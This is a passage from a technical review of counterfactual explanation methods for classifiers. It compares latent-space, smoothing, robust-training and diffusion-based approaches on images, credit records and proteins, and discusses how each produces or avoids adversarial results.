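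Both theorems describe a limiting case, and neither bounds how far a search can stray when the data have some thickness and the generator has some error, as they always do in practice. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* gives an example using simple artificial data with a hole in the middle. A trained flow represented the hole poorly, and with a VAE, plain gradient steps on z could stray from the data. To address this, the paper changes how the search measures distance in the latent space, so that paths through regions with little data count as longer.

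### Experiments with flows and other generators

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested their method on a spiral in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the exact distance to the data. The predictor had to distinguish the upper half of the spiral from the lower half. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the spiral was 2.34 when the search changed the points directly and 0.01 when it changed them in the latent space of a flow.

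They then turned fours into nines, made hair blond, and changed healthy chest X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart, each time continuing until the predictor was 99% confident. The flow's counterfactuals closed the gap at the top of the four, changed mostly the hair, and brightened the centre of the X-ray. They also made counterfactuals for a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping centre. Searching on pixels raised the predicted count without adding anyone to the picture, while searching through the flow added pedestrians.

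To check these results, they trained simpler classifiers (support vector machines) on the same tasks. The flow's counterfactuals changed these classifiers' predictions significantly more often than the pixel search's counterfactuals, and their nearest neighbours among real images belonged to the target class more often. Both results support the method, but the simpler classifier for X-rays was only 70% accurate, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

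A comparison with REVISE used the same flow and classifier for both methods. REVISE's distance term kept its counterfactuals closer to the originals in pixels, but the simpler classifier assigned fewer of them to the target class. One would expect this if a penalty on pixel distance favours small, scattered changes over visible ones.

A flow needs a lot of memory because every layer has as many numbers as the image. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the experiments used a GAN instead, which first requires finding a latent vector z that reproduces the original photograph. The reproduction is rarely exact. With a smaller GAN, an arm in one photograph was reproduced incorrectly before the search for a counterfactual began, and the counterfactuals changed the background more than the flow's did.

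### Adversarial examples among realistic images

Even a perfect generator can't prevent every adversarial counterfactual. Suppose a bank's predictor approves nearly everyone who earns between £30,130 and £30,140, because the few such applicants in the training data happened to repay their loans. An applicant on £30,000 could then get the loan by earning £130 more. Plenty of real people earn £30,130, so the changed record is realistic, but the extra £130 doesn't affect whether the applicant can repay.

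The generator doesn't damp this change, because real applicants differ in income. J Jᵀ removes directions in which the data don't vary and leaves the predictor's behaviour in the other directions unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorems concern only the generator and the data, so they can show that a counterfactual stays close to realistic images, but not that the change it makes is meaningful.

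Researchers have also used this kind of search to attack classifiers deliberately. Dombrowski and colleagues cite one group that optimised the latent variables of a GAN to produce adversarial examples and validated them against human observers.

### Measuring distance with a robust network

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) try to prevent both kinds of adversarial result by changing how the search measures distance. They compare images using the features of a robust network, which should respond more to visible content than to faint noise.

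Their method looks for a whole path of images instead of a single one. The path runs through points z₀, z₁, …, z_T, where z₀ is the embedding of the original image, and its cost is proportional to

Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Here hₖ is the output of the robust network's layer k, and wₖ is one divided by the number of values in that layer, which stops large layers from dominating. Squaring the differences favours gradual change. If the features have to move by 10 in total, a single jump gives a squared difference of 100, while the squared differences of ten equal steps add up to 10.

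The search has two phases. It begins with a real image of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog when the original shows a cat, and uses that image's embedding as the end of the path. For 200 steps, both ends stay fixed while the optimizer moves the points between them to lower the loss. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest route across a curved surface.

In the next 300 steps, the end of the path can move too, and the objective gains a classification loss for the final image. The weight on this loss starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. Also every 50 steps, the method shortens the path to end at the point closest to the original that already has the target prediction, then adds points to restore the path's resolution. The counterfactual therefore starts well inside the target class and moves back towards the original, whereas REVISE starts at the original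 and stops just across the boundary.

### Results on animal photographs

Zaher and colleagues compared five methods on AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. All five used the same generator, a GAN called StyleGAN2. The Riemannian methods in the table come from *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* and measure distance using either pixels or the features of the classifier being explained.

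| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Pixel distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 1.49 | 2.90 |
| Riemannian, pixels | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 1.85 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Zaher and colleagues | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 0.31 |

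FID here compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class, and robust FID does the same with features from a robust network. The semantic margin uses a robust network to find the 16 training images nearest to the counterfactual in the target class and the 16 nearest in other classes. It is the average distance to the images from other classes minus the average distance to those from the target class, so a positive margin means the counterfactual is closer to the target class. The last two columns give the distance between each counterfactual and its original, and lower is better.

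The flip rates are nearly useless for choosing between these methods. REVISE has the highest flip rate and the smallest pixel distance, yet its counterfactuals are on average closer to animals of the wrong class. Its pixel distance is low because REVISE minimises it.

REVISE's FID is 2.2 times that of the new method, but its robust FID is 5.5 times as high, so ordinary FID seems to miss much of what is wrong with REVISE's images. The difference between REVISE's own two scores, 18.5 for FID and 50.1 for robust FID, doesn't mean much by itself because the two metrics use different features.

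The new method has an advantage on FID and the semantic margin because both reward similarity to real images of the target class, and it starts from such an image while the others start from the original. It also has an advantage on flip rate, because every search begins with the target prediction and only has to keep it. 95% of the searches did, but only 37% did when Zaher and colleagues held the weight on the classification loss at 0.0001 throughout.

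The other advantage is that the scores resemble the method's objective. The method minimises distance in a robust network's features, and the robust FID, the semantic margin and the robust distance are all computed from such features. Zaher and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the margin and the distance with a different robust network (Inception-V3) from the one that guides the search (ResNet-50). But both networks were trained to resist similar changes, so their measurements probably match each other better than either matches a person's judgement.

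Zaher and colleagues ran the cat-to-dog search 15 times per cat, each time starting from a different dog. The results for each cat differed from one another only about a fifth as much as two random photographs of dogs do, so the counterfactuals aren't just copies of the starting image. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the starting image and how much from the robust distance. Giving REVISE the same starting image would help separate the two effects.

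The results also depend on the classifier. When Zaher and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with a robust one, the robust FID of Dombrowski and colleagues' method fell from 39.7 to 16.6, closing about three quarters of the gap to the new method.

The reported scores also vary between experiments. In a test of different robust networks, the new method's default settings gave a semantic margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1, compared with 0.74 and 9.1 elsewhere. Even the lower margin is well above the other methods' margins, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

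The method takes 3.4 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.6 for the plain latent search and 5.7 for the Riemannian one. The need for a robust network trained on the same kind of data is a bigger obstacle to using it elsewhere. Zaher and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and they warn that its distances become less meaningful for images unlike those. They tested only images, and note that text or graphs would need their own generators and robust features. Proteins presumably would too.

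### Two meanings of "on-manifold"

Papers on these methods often call a counterfactual "on-manifold", meaning either that the generator can produce the image or that the image is realistic. Zaher and colleagues define the data manifold as everything the generator can produce. Every counterfactual in their comparison came from the same generator, so all of them are on-manifold by that definition. Yet they call many of the other methods' results "off-manifold", including a face stretched out of shape and a leaf with an unnatural spike, so there they must mean that the images are unrealistic.

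REVISE's impossible credit record shows the same difference, since a generator produced it but no client could have it. The requirement that the generator can produce an input excludes nothing if the generator is a normalising flow. A flow is invertible over the whole input space, so every possible image, including static and every adversarial example, has a z that produces it. The damping protects a search through a flow, together with the fact that unrealistic images have improbable values of z.

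### Other additions to the search

Several other methods keep the latent search but add something that could expose or prevent adversarial results. For example, Zeid and Bender guide a large pretrained model through the intermediate stages of generating an image, instead of changing a single z.

Goldwasser and Hooker also describe what changed. Their search resembles that of Dombrowski and colleagues, with an off-the-shelf generator and no distance penalty. Separate models then estimate attributes such as lipstick, glasses or grey hair in the original and in the counterfactual, and the differences between the two sets of estimates serve as scores. If the prediction flips but none of the estimates changes, the counterfactual may well be adversarial.

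However, the scores cover only labelled attributes. In one counterfactual for a gender classifier, the person's hair became much shorter, but the scores didn't reflect this because the dataset has no label for hair length. For speed, Goldwasser and Hooker also estimate the attributes from z with simple linear models. A small shift spread over many latent numbers could move such a score without visibly changing the face, just as it can move a predictor's logit. Goldwasser and Hooker didn't benchmark the method widely because they aimed to make it easy to use.

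*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A latent search usually stops just after crossing the predictor's decision boundary, which may differ from the true boundary between the classes. An image that the predictor only just classifies as a 6 may therefore lack the features of a real 6.

Their method trains a network to move an embedding in two directions, instead of following the predictor's gradient. Moving it one way under the label 8 removes what makes the digit an 8 and leaves the handwriting style, and moving it back under the label 6 adds what makes a 6. Small moves blend the two digits gradually until the prediction changes. An optional second stage then removes slightly less than it adds, which pushes the image further into the target class. Because the predictor supplies only labels, the search can't follow a gradient to the predictor's quirks,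 although it could still come across one by chance.

On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the resulting images got the target label, or 99.1% with the second stage, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search on z. A test on galaxy photographs is more informative. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, then added counterfactuals to its training set, labelled with their target classes. Adding all the ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding those from the second stage instead raised it to 82.4%. Many of the ordinary counterfactuals probably still looked like their original class, so their new labels were wrong.

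The second stage makes the explanation less useful for understanding the predictor, because it moves the image past the point where the prediction changed. The final image therefore shows what a typical member of the target class looks like more than what changed the decision.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, put back the probability that REVISE's objective leaves out. Their method, PLACE, searches the latent space of an autoencoder and uses a separate flow to estimate how probable each z is within the target class. It adds the term

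−log p(z | target class)

to the loss, along with penalties on the distance in z and on the visible difference between the images. The extra term should discourage the search from moving to unusual values of z, which the theorems of Dombrowski and colleagues leave open.

The results raise doubts about whether this probability measures realism. On photographs of faces, Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and CLARITY, a method that smooths the decision boundary by training several classifiers in the latent space. All three methods flipped every prediction.

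| Method | Log probability density (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. REVISE reached the most probable values of z but had by far the worst FID, possibly because the most probable point of a distribution with many dimensions can be very unlike a typical one. A bell-shaped distribution is densest at its centre, but with hundreds of dimensions almost no samples fall near it. On handwritten digits, PLACE reached a higher density than the other two methods (−121 against −134 and −136), but Lenkiewicz and colleagues report no FID there. They also didn't test whether the flips carry over to a second model, so it is unknown how many of PLACE's counterfactuals are adversarial.

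## Smoothing the classifier or training it to be robust

A generative model limits where the search can go but doesn't fix the predictor's quirks. Another remedy is to change the gradient, either by searching with a smoothed copy of the predictor or by retraining the predictor to be more robust.

The distance condition suggests why this could work. The shortest step that flips a prediction is about |f(z₀)| / ‖∇f(z₀)‖ long, so halving the gradient doubles that length if the starting logit stays the same. In the invented protein with 20 positions, reaching 95% confidence moved each row by 0.84, too little to change an amino acid. If every weight were 0.025 instead of 0.05 and the logit still started at −3, each row would have to move by 1.68, more than the 1.5 needed for a new amino acid. The decoded sequence could then change before the search succeeded.

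### When a smaller gradient helps

A smaller gradient doesn't always put the decision boundary farther away. Halving a predictor's logit halves its gradient, but a starting logit of −3 also becomes −1.5, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Only the distance to a fixed confidence grows. If the gradient originally had length 1, the distance to 95% confidence would rise from 5.9 to 8.9.

The direction of the gradient matters too. In the earlier example with hair colour and noise, the predictor had a gradient of (1, 10). Halving both entries gives (0.5, 5), and the search still changes the noise ten times as much as the hair. Smoothing removes the shortcut only if it reduces the response to noise much more than the response to hair colour, for instance by changing the gradient to (1, 0.1). Adversarial training is meant to do this directly, by adding slightly altered inputs to the training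 data with their original labels.

### A smoothed copy of the predictor

SCE, the method of Bender and colleagues, searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed surrogate of the predictor. Ideally, each step would use the predictor's gradient averaged over a neighbourhood of the current image. To approximate this with less computation, they distil the predictor into a second network, which they train to have a steadier gradient. Zeid and Bender use the same kind of surrogate in SCE-LITE-HQ and explain what each addition to the training does.

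One addition, MixUp, blends pairs of training images and their labels:

x̃ = α · xᵢ + (1 − α) · xⱼ and ỹ = α · yᵢ + (1 − α) · yⱼ

A blend of 70% of a smiling photograph and 30% of an unsmiling one gets the label 0.7. This encourages the surrogate's output to change gradually between the two images instead of jumping.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer values such as 0.95 and 0.05. Raising the surrogate's logit above about 2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, then no longer lowers the training loss. Zeid and Bender argue correctly that smaller logits bring smaller gradients, but shrinking all the logits does not move the decision boundary, as we saw with the halved logit.

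For adversarial training, they use the small change to each training image that raises the surrogate's loss the most.

The last addition is in the hidden units, where the surrogate replaces ReLU with a combination of Softplus and LeakyReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, while the slope of Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), rises gradually, from 0.27 at −1 to 0.73 at 1. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs so that the gradient doesn't vanish there. Its slope still jumps at zero, although Zeid and Bender write that these substitutions make the gradient continuous everywhere.

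Bender and colleagues tested the parts of SCE by removing them one at a time on the artificial Square images. The table shows the two removals most relevant here. The non-adversarial rate is again the share of flips that carry over to a second distilled model.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both models | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
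| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the generative model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 20.1% | 32.8% |

Without smoothing, the search hardly ever flipped a prediction, so the 50% in that row is based on very few flips. Bender and colleagues suggest that such searches get stuck in local minima or on plateaus, where the predictor's output barely changes. This failure differs from the one in the protein study, where the unsmoothed search flipped every prediction.

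Removing the generative model led to the more familiar problem of adversarial results. The search still flipped nearly half the predictions, but most of those flips did not carry over. So on these images, the generative model did more than the surrogate to prevent adversarial results, while the search needed the surrogate to make progress. Only four numbers determine each Square image, so results might differ on real photographs.

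They do in SCE-LITE-HQ (March 2026). In the hair-colour experiment mentioned earlier, Zeid and Bender compared several sources for the gradient, searching through the same pretrained image generator each time. The flip rates in the table are calculated from the other two columns, assuming that the second model flipped only when the original predictor did.

| Source of the gradient | Flip rate (calculated) | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped the second model |
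|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor | 63% | 44.4% | 28% |
| Integrated gradients | 65% | 55.4% | 36% |
| SmoothGrad | 70% | 80.0% | 56% |
| Smoothed surrogate | 83% | 86.7% | 72% |

With the original gradient, the search flipped most predictions, but more than half of those flips did not carry over to the second model. Here smoothing did reduce adversarial results, even though the search already used a generative model. The second model's resemblance to the surrogate can't explain all of this, since SmoothGrad's averaged gradients did almost as well.

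Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the input, helped less, improving the non-adversarial rate by only 11 points. Multiplying its result by SmoothGrad's lowered the rate to 29.5%, worse than with no smoothing. Zeid and Bender point out that attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, were not designed to guide a search.

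### Retraining the protein predictor

Kłos and colleagues cite the work on SCE as their reason for smoothing, but they retrain the protein predictor with four changes instead of using a surrogate.

Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most about 1. The activation functions are also replaced with Softplus, whose slope never exceeds 1, so the gradient of the whole network should have length at most about 1.

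A third change adds a penalty of 0.001 · ‖∇f(z)‖² to the training loss. At the original fluorescence predictor's average gradient length of 2.21, this penalty is only about 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 loss for a correct prediction with 95% confidence.

The fourth change directly targets counterfactuals that decode back to the original. For each training protein, Kłos and colleagues move every number in the embedding by 0.01, in whichever direction favours the wrong class, and decode the result. If the sequence is unchanged, they add the altered embedding to the training data with the original label. This penalises the predictor for changing its answer inside the decoding region, where the protein is the same by definition. They leave out altered embeddings that decode to a different sequence, which is sensible because a real mutation might change the protein's properties.

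The table shows the predictors before and after these changes. AUROC again measures how often a predictor correctly ranks two proteins from opposite classes. The last column repeats the earlier estimate of how far each number must move to raise the logit from −3 to 2.944, and adds estimates based on the new gradient lengths.

| Task | Average gradient length | AUROC | Estimated movement per number |
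|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | 2.21 → 1.10 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.005 → 0.011 |
| Stability | 1.38 → 0.36 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.020 → 0.077 |
| Enzyme activity | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.93 | 0.051 → 0.056 |

Smoothing did not reduce accuracy by this measure. The enzyme predictor improved the most, probably because the gradient penalty and the altered embeddings reduced the overfitting that Kłos and colleagues suspected.

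The gradient lengths are a less convincing explanation for the drop in adversarial results. The reduction of "up to 4×" that Kłos and colleagues report applies only to stability. For enzyme activity, the change is smaller than the variation between training runs. The plain gradient search could also move each number by about 0.5, which on these estimates is several times the change needed to flip the prediction of any smoothed predictor. The search might well flip those predictions too and still return the original sequence.

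Kłos and colleagues' complete method has an adversarial rate of only 1% to 3%, but its five-position limit and stopping rule probably help too. Their ablation shows that smoothing contributes, but they give no figures for the four changes, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The altered embeddings could account for much of the low rate, since they can reduce the predictor's response in exactly the directions that don't affect the decoder's output, without changing the average gradient much.

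Even so, those embeddings cover only a small part of the decoding region. A movement of 0.01 per number is about twice what flipped the original fluorescence predictor, but half of what flipped the stability predictor and a fifth of what flipped the enzyme predictor. A predictor could stay steady within that range and still flip farther out, where the decoder still returns the same protein. A natural extension would be to train on embeddings that are moved farther but still decode to the original protein.

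### Robust image classifiers

If a classifier is robust enough, a search on pixels can produce visible changes without a generative model. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) say these counterfactuals require robustness, because a search on an ordinary classifier adds only noise.

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched within a fixed distance of the original image for the one with the highest probability of the target class. They ran this search on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on two robust versions. The ordinary network became confident without any meaningful change to the image, while the robust networks did so only when the search added recognisable features of the target class. Boreiko and colleagues credit earlier work, including Santurkar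 and colleagues (2019), with the observation that robust classifiers have strong generative properties.

Even with a robust classifier, the choice of distance mattered. When Boreiko and colleagues limited the sum of squared pixel changes, the search altered the background as well as the object. Limiting the sum of absolute changes instead gave a few pixels unnatural colours. Raising each absolute change to the power of 1.5 before summing was a compromise between the two.

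Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for 94 images. They said the counterfactuals made with the compromise distance introduced meaningful features of the target class in 63% of judgements, but looked realistic in only 38%. A robust classifier therefore makes the changes easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee a plausible image.

Smoothing a classifier or training it to be robust usually makes it less accurate, as in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Boreiko and colleagues' robust networks classified about 58% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

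In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) found that the accuracy lost through robust training varies with the data. Senthilkumar trained small networks on handwritten digits and on tabular Californian housing data, using attacks of different strengths. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered data and the average distance between its counterfactuals and the nearest real examples of the target class. Lower distances mean more plausible counterfactuals, but distances can't be compared between the two datasets because their scales differ.

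| Data | Training | Accuracy | Distance, stopping at 50% confidence | Distance, continuing further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| | Weak attacks | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| | Strong attacks | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 85.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| | Weak attacks | 84.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| | Strong attacks | 77.1% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

For digits, adversarial training with even weak attacks made the counterfactuals noticeably more plausible without reducing accuracy. For housing, training with strong attacks lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points. It made counterfactuals just across the boundary more plausible, but those from longer searches less so. Senthilkumar suggests that the training moved the region most typical of each class, according to the network, away from the real data. Small changes rarely alter what an image shows,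 but they can alter what a table record means, so keeping the original label on an altered record may sometimes be wrong.

### Counterfactuals as training data

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, put the search inside the training process. In each round they generate counterfactuals for some of the training examples and compare every finished counterfactual x′ with a real example x⁺ of its target class. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the logits from growing too large, the training objective is

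classification loss + λ₁ · [M(x′) − M(x⁺)] + λ₂ · adversarial loss

where M is the model's logit for the target class. Minimising the middle term lowers the target logit of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example. If the search has reached the target class through an unrealistic input, the next version of the model will give that input a lower score. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two logits become similar and the term has less effect.

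The adversarial loss reuses the early steps of each search. Altmeyer and colleagues take the last point at which no feature has moved by more than a small limit and train the model to keep the original label there. This adversarial training takes little extra computation because the search has already computed those points.

They tested small networks on nine datasets, four of them artificial. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class by an average of 16%. The largest reduction, 59%, was on artificial data arranged in circles. The reduction was about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets, close to zero on the fourth, and 6% on handwritten digits. The reduction of "up to 90%" that they highlight also comes from the circles dataset, but is measured differently. Their models also withstood adversarial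 attacks much better than ordinary models, some of which fell to almost zero accuracy.

Accuracy on unaltered data was largely the same, except for a substantial drop on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that meaningless associations inflated the ordinary model's accuracy there, because that accuracy fell especially fast under attack. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile features can be truly predictive, so the lost accuracy may have been real.

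Searches also flipped the classifier's prediction less often, with the success rate falling from 99% to 68% on census data and from 100% to 72% on credit-card default data. Altmeyer and colleagues don't consider this a shortcoming, since the training is meant to remove implausible counterfactuals that need only small changes to the input, and longer searches would succeed more often. But an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan is still worse off when the search fails to produce an explanation.

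The search method used during training also mattered. REVISE, which searches through a generative model, often gave smaller improvements than a search designed to reflect what the classifier has learned, and sometimes made the counterfactuals less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to REVISE's reliance on its generator. If the generator already keeps unrealistic inputs out of the search, training has fewer of the classifier's mistakes to correct.

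### Which model the counterfactual explains

Suppose the bank from the loan example retrains its predictor so that the number of pets no longer matters. A counterfactual for the new predictor would raise the refused applicant's income and leave the number of pets unchanged. That might be good advice for the next application, but it would misdescribe the decision the bank has already made, in which pets counted.

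SCE avoids part of this problem. It takes its gradients from the surrogate, but it checks the original predictor after every step and stops only when that model's prediction has flipped. Every successful counterfactual therefore flips the original model's prediction, though the surrogate affects which counterfactual the search finds.

This can still miss a feature that the original predictor uses. If smoothing had removed the surrogate's response to pets, the search would raise the applicant's income until the original predictor approved the loan. That counterfactual would be correct, but it wouldn't show an auditor that pets also affect the decision. A surrogate may also lead the search to an input that doesn't change the original prediction. On ordinary photographs of faces, SCE flipped 81% of predictions about smiling, while the three older methods flipped 99% or 100%. A mismatch between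 surrogate and predictor is one possible reason, though Bender and colleagues did not test for it.

SCE-LITE-HQ is less closely tied to the original predictor. Its published procedure runs for a fixed number of steps without consulting that predictor, and changes in the predictor's decision are counted only afterwards. As written, three of the four terms in the surrogate's training loss also use the training labels instead of the predictor's outputs. Where the predictor is wrong, these terms pull the surrogate away from the model it is supposed to imitate. SmoothGrad doesn't have this problem because it needs no surrogate.

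Kłos and colleagues generate counterfactuals for the retrained protein predictor. This is reasonable for a protein engineer, since the new predictor is at least as accurate as the old one and can replace it. But the comparison with plain gradient search involves different models, because the 100% adversarial rate was measured on the original predictors and the rates of 1% to 3% on the smoothed ones. Running the new counterfactuals through the original predictors would show whether the two models respond to the same mutations.

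Altmeyer and colleagues defend retraining by arguing that developers should train models to yield plausible explanations, instead of relying on a search method to find plausible ones for any model. This suits a developer who can still change the model before using it, but not someone who has to explain a decision by a model already in use.

An explanation of a robust model can sometimes reveal a flaw that other models share. Boreiko and colleagues found that their robust classifier associated watermarks with Granny Smith apples because of a bias in the ImageNet training images. Other ImageNet classifiers had the same flaw, but the researchers had to test them to find out.

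### Smoothing and rugged protein landscapes

Smoothing assumes that small changes to an input should have small effects. Kłos and colleagues warn that this may be wrong for proteins, whose landscapes are rugged. A single mutation can abruptly change what a protein does, partly because its effect depends on the other mutations. They see no reason to expect an accurate predictor to be smooth either. As an alternative, they suggest filtering out only variation above a chosen frequency, which would flatten the landscape less. They warn about "Gaussian smoothing", which isn't one of their four changes, but the concern applies to some of those changes too.

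It applies least to training on altered embeddings, which all decode to the original protein, so any variation in the prediction among them can't reflect a real difference between proteins. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty are less selective because they also limit the slope between different proteins. If the gradient's length can't exceed 1, two proteins with logits of −3 and 2.944 must have embeddings at least 5.9 apart. A single mutation that moves the embedding by less than that couldn't take the predictor from 5% to 95% confidence, even if it switched the real protein from dark to bright.

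The AUROC figures show no such loss, but they average over many pairs of proteins, most of which probably differ by more than one critical mutation. The stability and enzyme activity datasets also lack the middle third of the measurements. A more sensitive test would compare how often the original and smoothed predictors correctly classify both proteins in pairs that differ by one amino acid and belong to opposite classes.

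## Projecting each step with a diffusion model

Smoothing and robust training change the gradient that a search follows. Another remedy is to clean the changed input with a diffusion model at every step, without changing the predictor. Kłos and colleagues use both remedies in their protein method, so it is hard to tell which one keeps the method's adversarial rate low. Several image methods use only the diffusion model, so they show its effect more clearly.

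### How the filter removes a faint pattern

A diffusion filter first mixes the image x with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a sets the noise level, from pure noise at a = 0 to no noise at a = 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. If the noise level is low, the outline and features of a face are still recognisable in the noisy image, so the model reproduces them and generates only the finest detail anew.

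Adding noise would not be enough by itself. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Suppose an adversarial pattern shifts each value by 0.02, up or down, and the noise has a typical size of 0.2. The noise hides the pattern in any single pixel. But if a predictor adds up all the values with signs that match the pattern, the pattern shifts the sum by 983 and the noise shifts it by only about 44, so the prediction still flips.

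Denoising tends to remove the pattern along with the noise, because the model was trained on real photographs, which don't contain it. The result is close to the original image. A smile usually survives, because many of the training photographs contain smiles. If the predictor receives only images filtered this way, a search can flip its prediction only through changes that survive the filter.

### ACE

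ACE, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, puts the filter F inside the usual objective:

ℓ(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

The search still changes the image x′, but the loss depends on the predictor's output for the filtered image F(x′). For small photographs of faces, the filter uses 5 of 50 noise steps. Jeanneret and colleagues chose this number by checking that a filtered photograph looked like the original and received the same prediction.

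The search takes 50 steps with a standard adversarial attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent also works but needs twice as many steps. Each gradient has to pass back through all five denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. This backward pass also weakens the gradient in directions that the filter suppresses, as a generator does in a latent search.

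Because the filter can also alter unrelated features, ACE compares the result of the search with the original and marks the regions that differ most. It then adds noise to the result again and removes the noise step by step, each time replacing everything outside the marked regions with an equally noisy copy of the original. The finished image matches the original outside those regions.

In an ablation on the smile task, this last stage lowered the images' sFID, the version of FID that compares separate halves of the dataset, from 4.63 to 3.97 (lower is better). It also reduced the average number of changed attributes per face, as measured by a separate classifier, from 3.48 to 2.94. Running the unfinished images through the shortened filter raised the sFID to 10.30, while the full filter gave 4.61. The predictor therefore receives fairly poor images during the search, which is the tradeoff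 for keeping the number of denoising steps small in ACE.

The ablation also gives flip rates of 99.9% for smiling and 99.4% for age in the finished images. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) remeasured ACE with the same classifier and diffusion model in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, and found flip rates of 97.6% and 77.5% for what appear to be the same two versions of the method.

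The last stage may explain part of the gap, since the predictor has no influence on it. When Weng and colleagues added this stage to the end of their own search, the flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64.0% for smiling and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. This stage also adds and removes noise, which may have erased faint patterns that some of the lost flips depended on. Other flips may have needed changes outside the marked regions. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

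The filter can also let through changes that aren't sensible. Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on street scenes with a classifier that decides whether a car should drive forward or slow down. ACE flipped nearly every prediction, in some cases by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings. The filter lets a red patch on a wall through because it is visible, even though a driver wouldn't brake for it. ACE flipped predictions less reliably on ImageNet photographs of similar animals, with rates from 47% to 97% depending on the animals and the distance.

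### Steering the denoising instead

Other methods add noise to the image once, then steer it towards the target class while the diffusion model removes the noise. Ordinary classifiers work badly on noisy images, and Oueslati and colleagues point out that these methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduces DiME, which adds noise to the input image for 60 of the diffusion model's 200 steps. Before each denoising step, DiME makes a fully denoised copy of the current image, computes the predictor's gradient on that copy, and uses the gradient to shift the next, slightly less noisy image. The copies alone take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the diffusion model. With them, DiME flipped 97.9% of predictions, compared with 19.7% when the predictor received the noisy image directly.

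Weng and colleagues' FastDiME estimates the clean copy in a single step by subtracting the noise that the diffusion model predicts. The estimate is blurry at first, but the method takes 46 minutes for 1,000 faces, compared with 12 hours for DiME and over 2 hours for ACE. During the second half of the search, FastDiME also restricts changes to the regions that differ most from the original, so the predictor's gradient can make up for any changes this removes. The flip rate stays at about 99%.

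Neither method passes the gradient back through the denoising, so both lose one of the two ways a latent search reduces noise. They also keep adding gradients until the image is almost finished, when few denoising steps remain to remove a faint pattern.

This might help explain why far fewer of DiME's flips than ACE's carried over to a second model on the tagged faces. But on the tissue images, more of DiME's flips carried over than ACE's, so it can't be the whole explanation.

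If DiME fails to flip a prediction, it runs again with a stronger gradient. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that too strong a gradient produces noise that the diffusion model can't recognise and turns into artefacts. These artefacts may happen to affect the classifier. In their tests, the strongest setting flipped 97.7% of predictions, compared with 80.1% for the weakest, but gave less realistic images.

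Weng and colleagues attribute most of their failures to a related problem, in which the search produces an unrealistic image that flips the classifier's prediction, and the guidance stops before the face has meaningfully changed. They suggest that a robust classifier might solve this, but reject it for explanations because the aim is to explain any classifier, robust or not.

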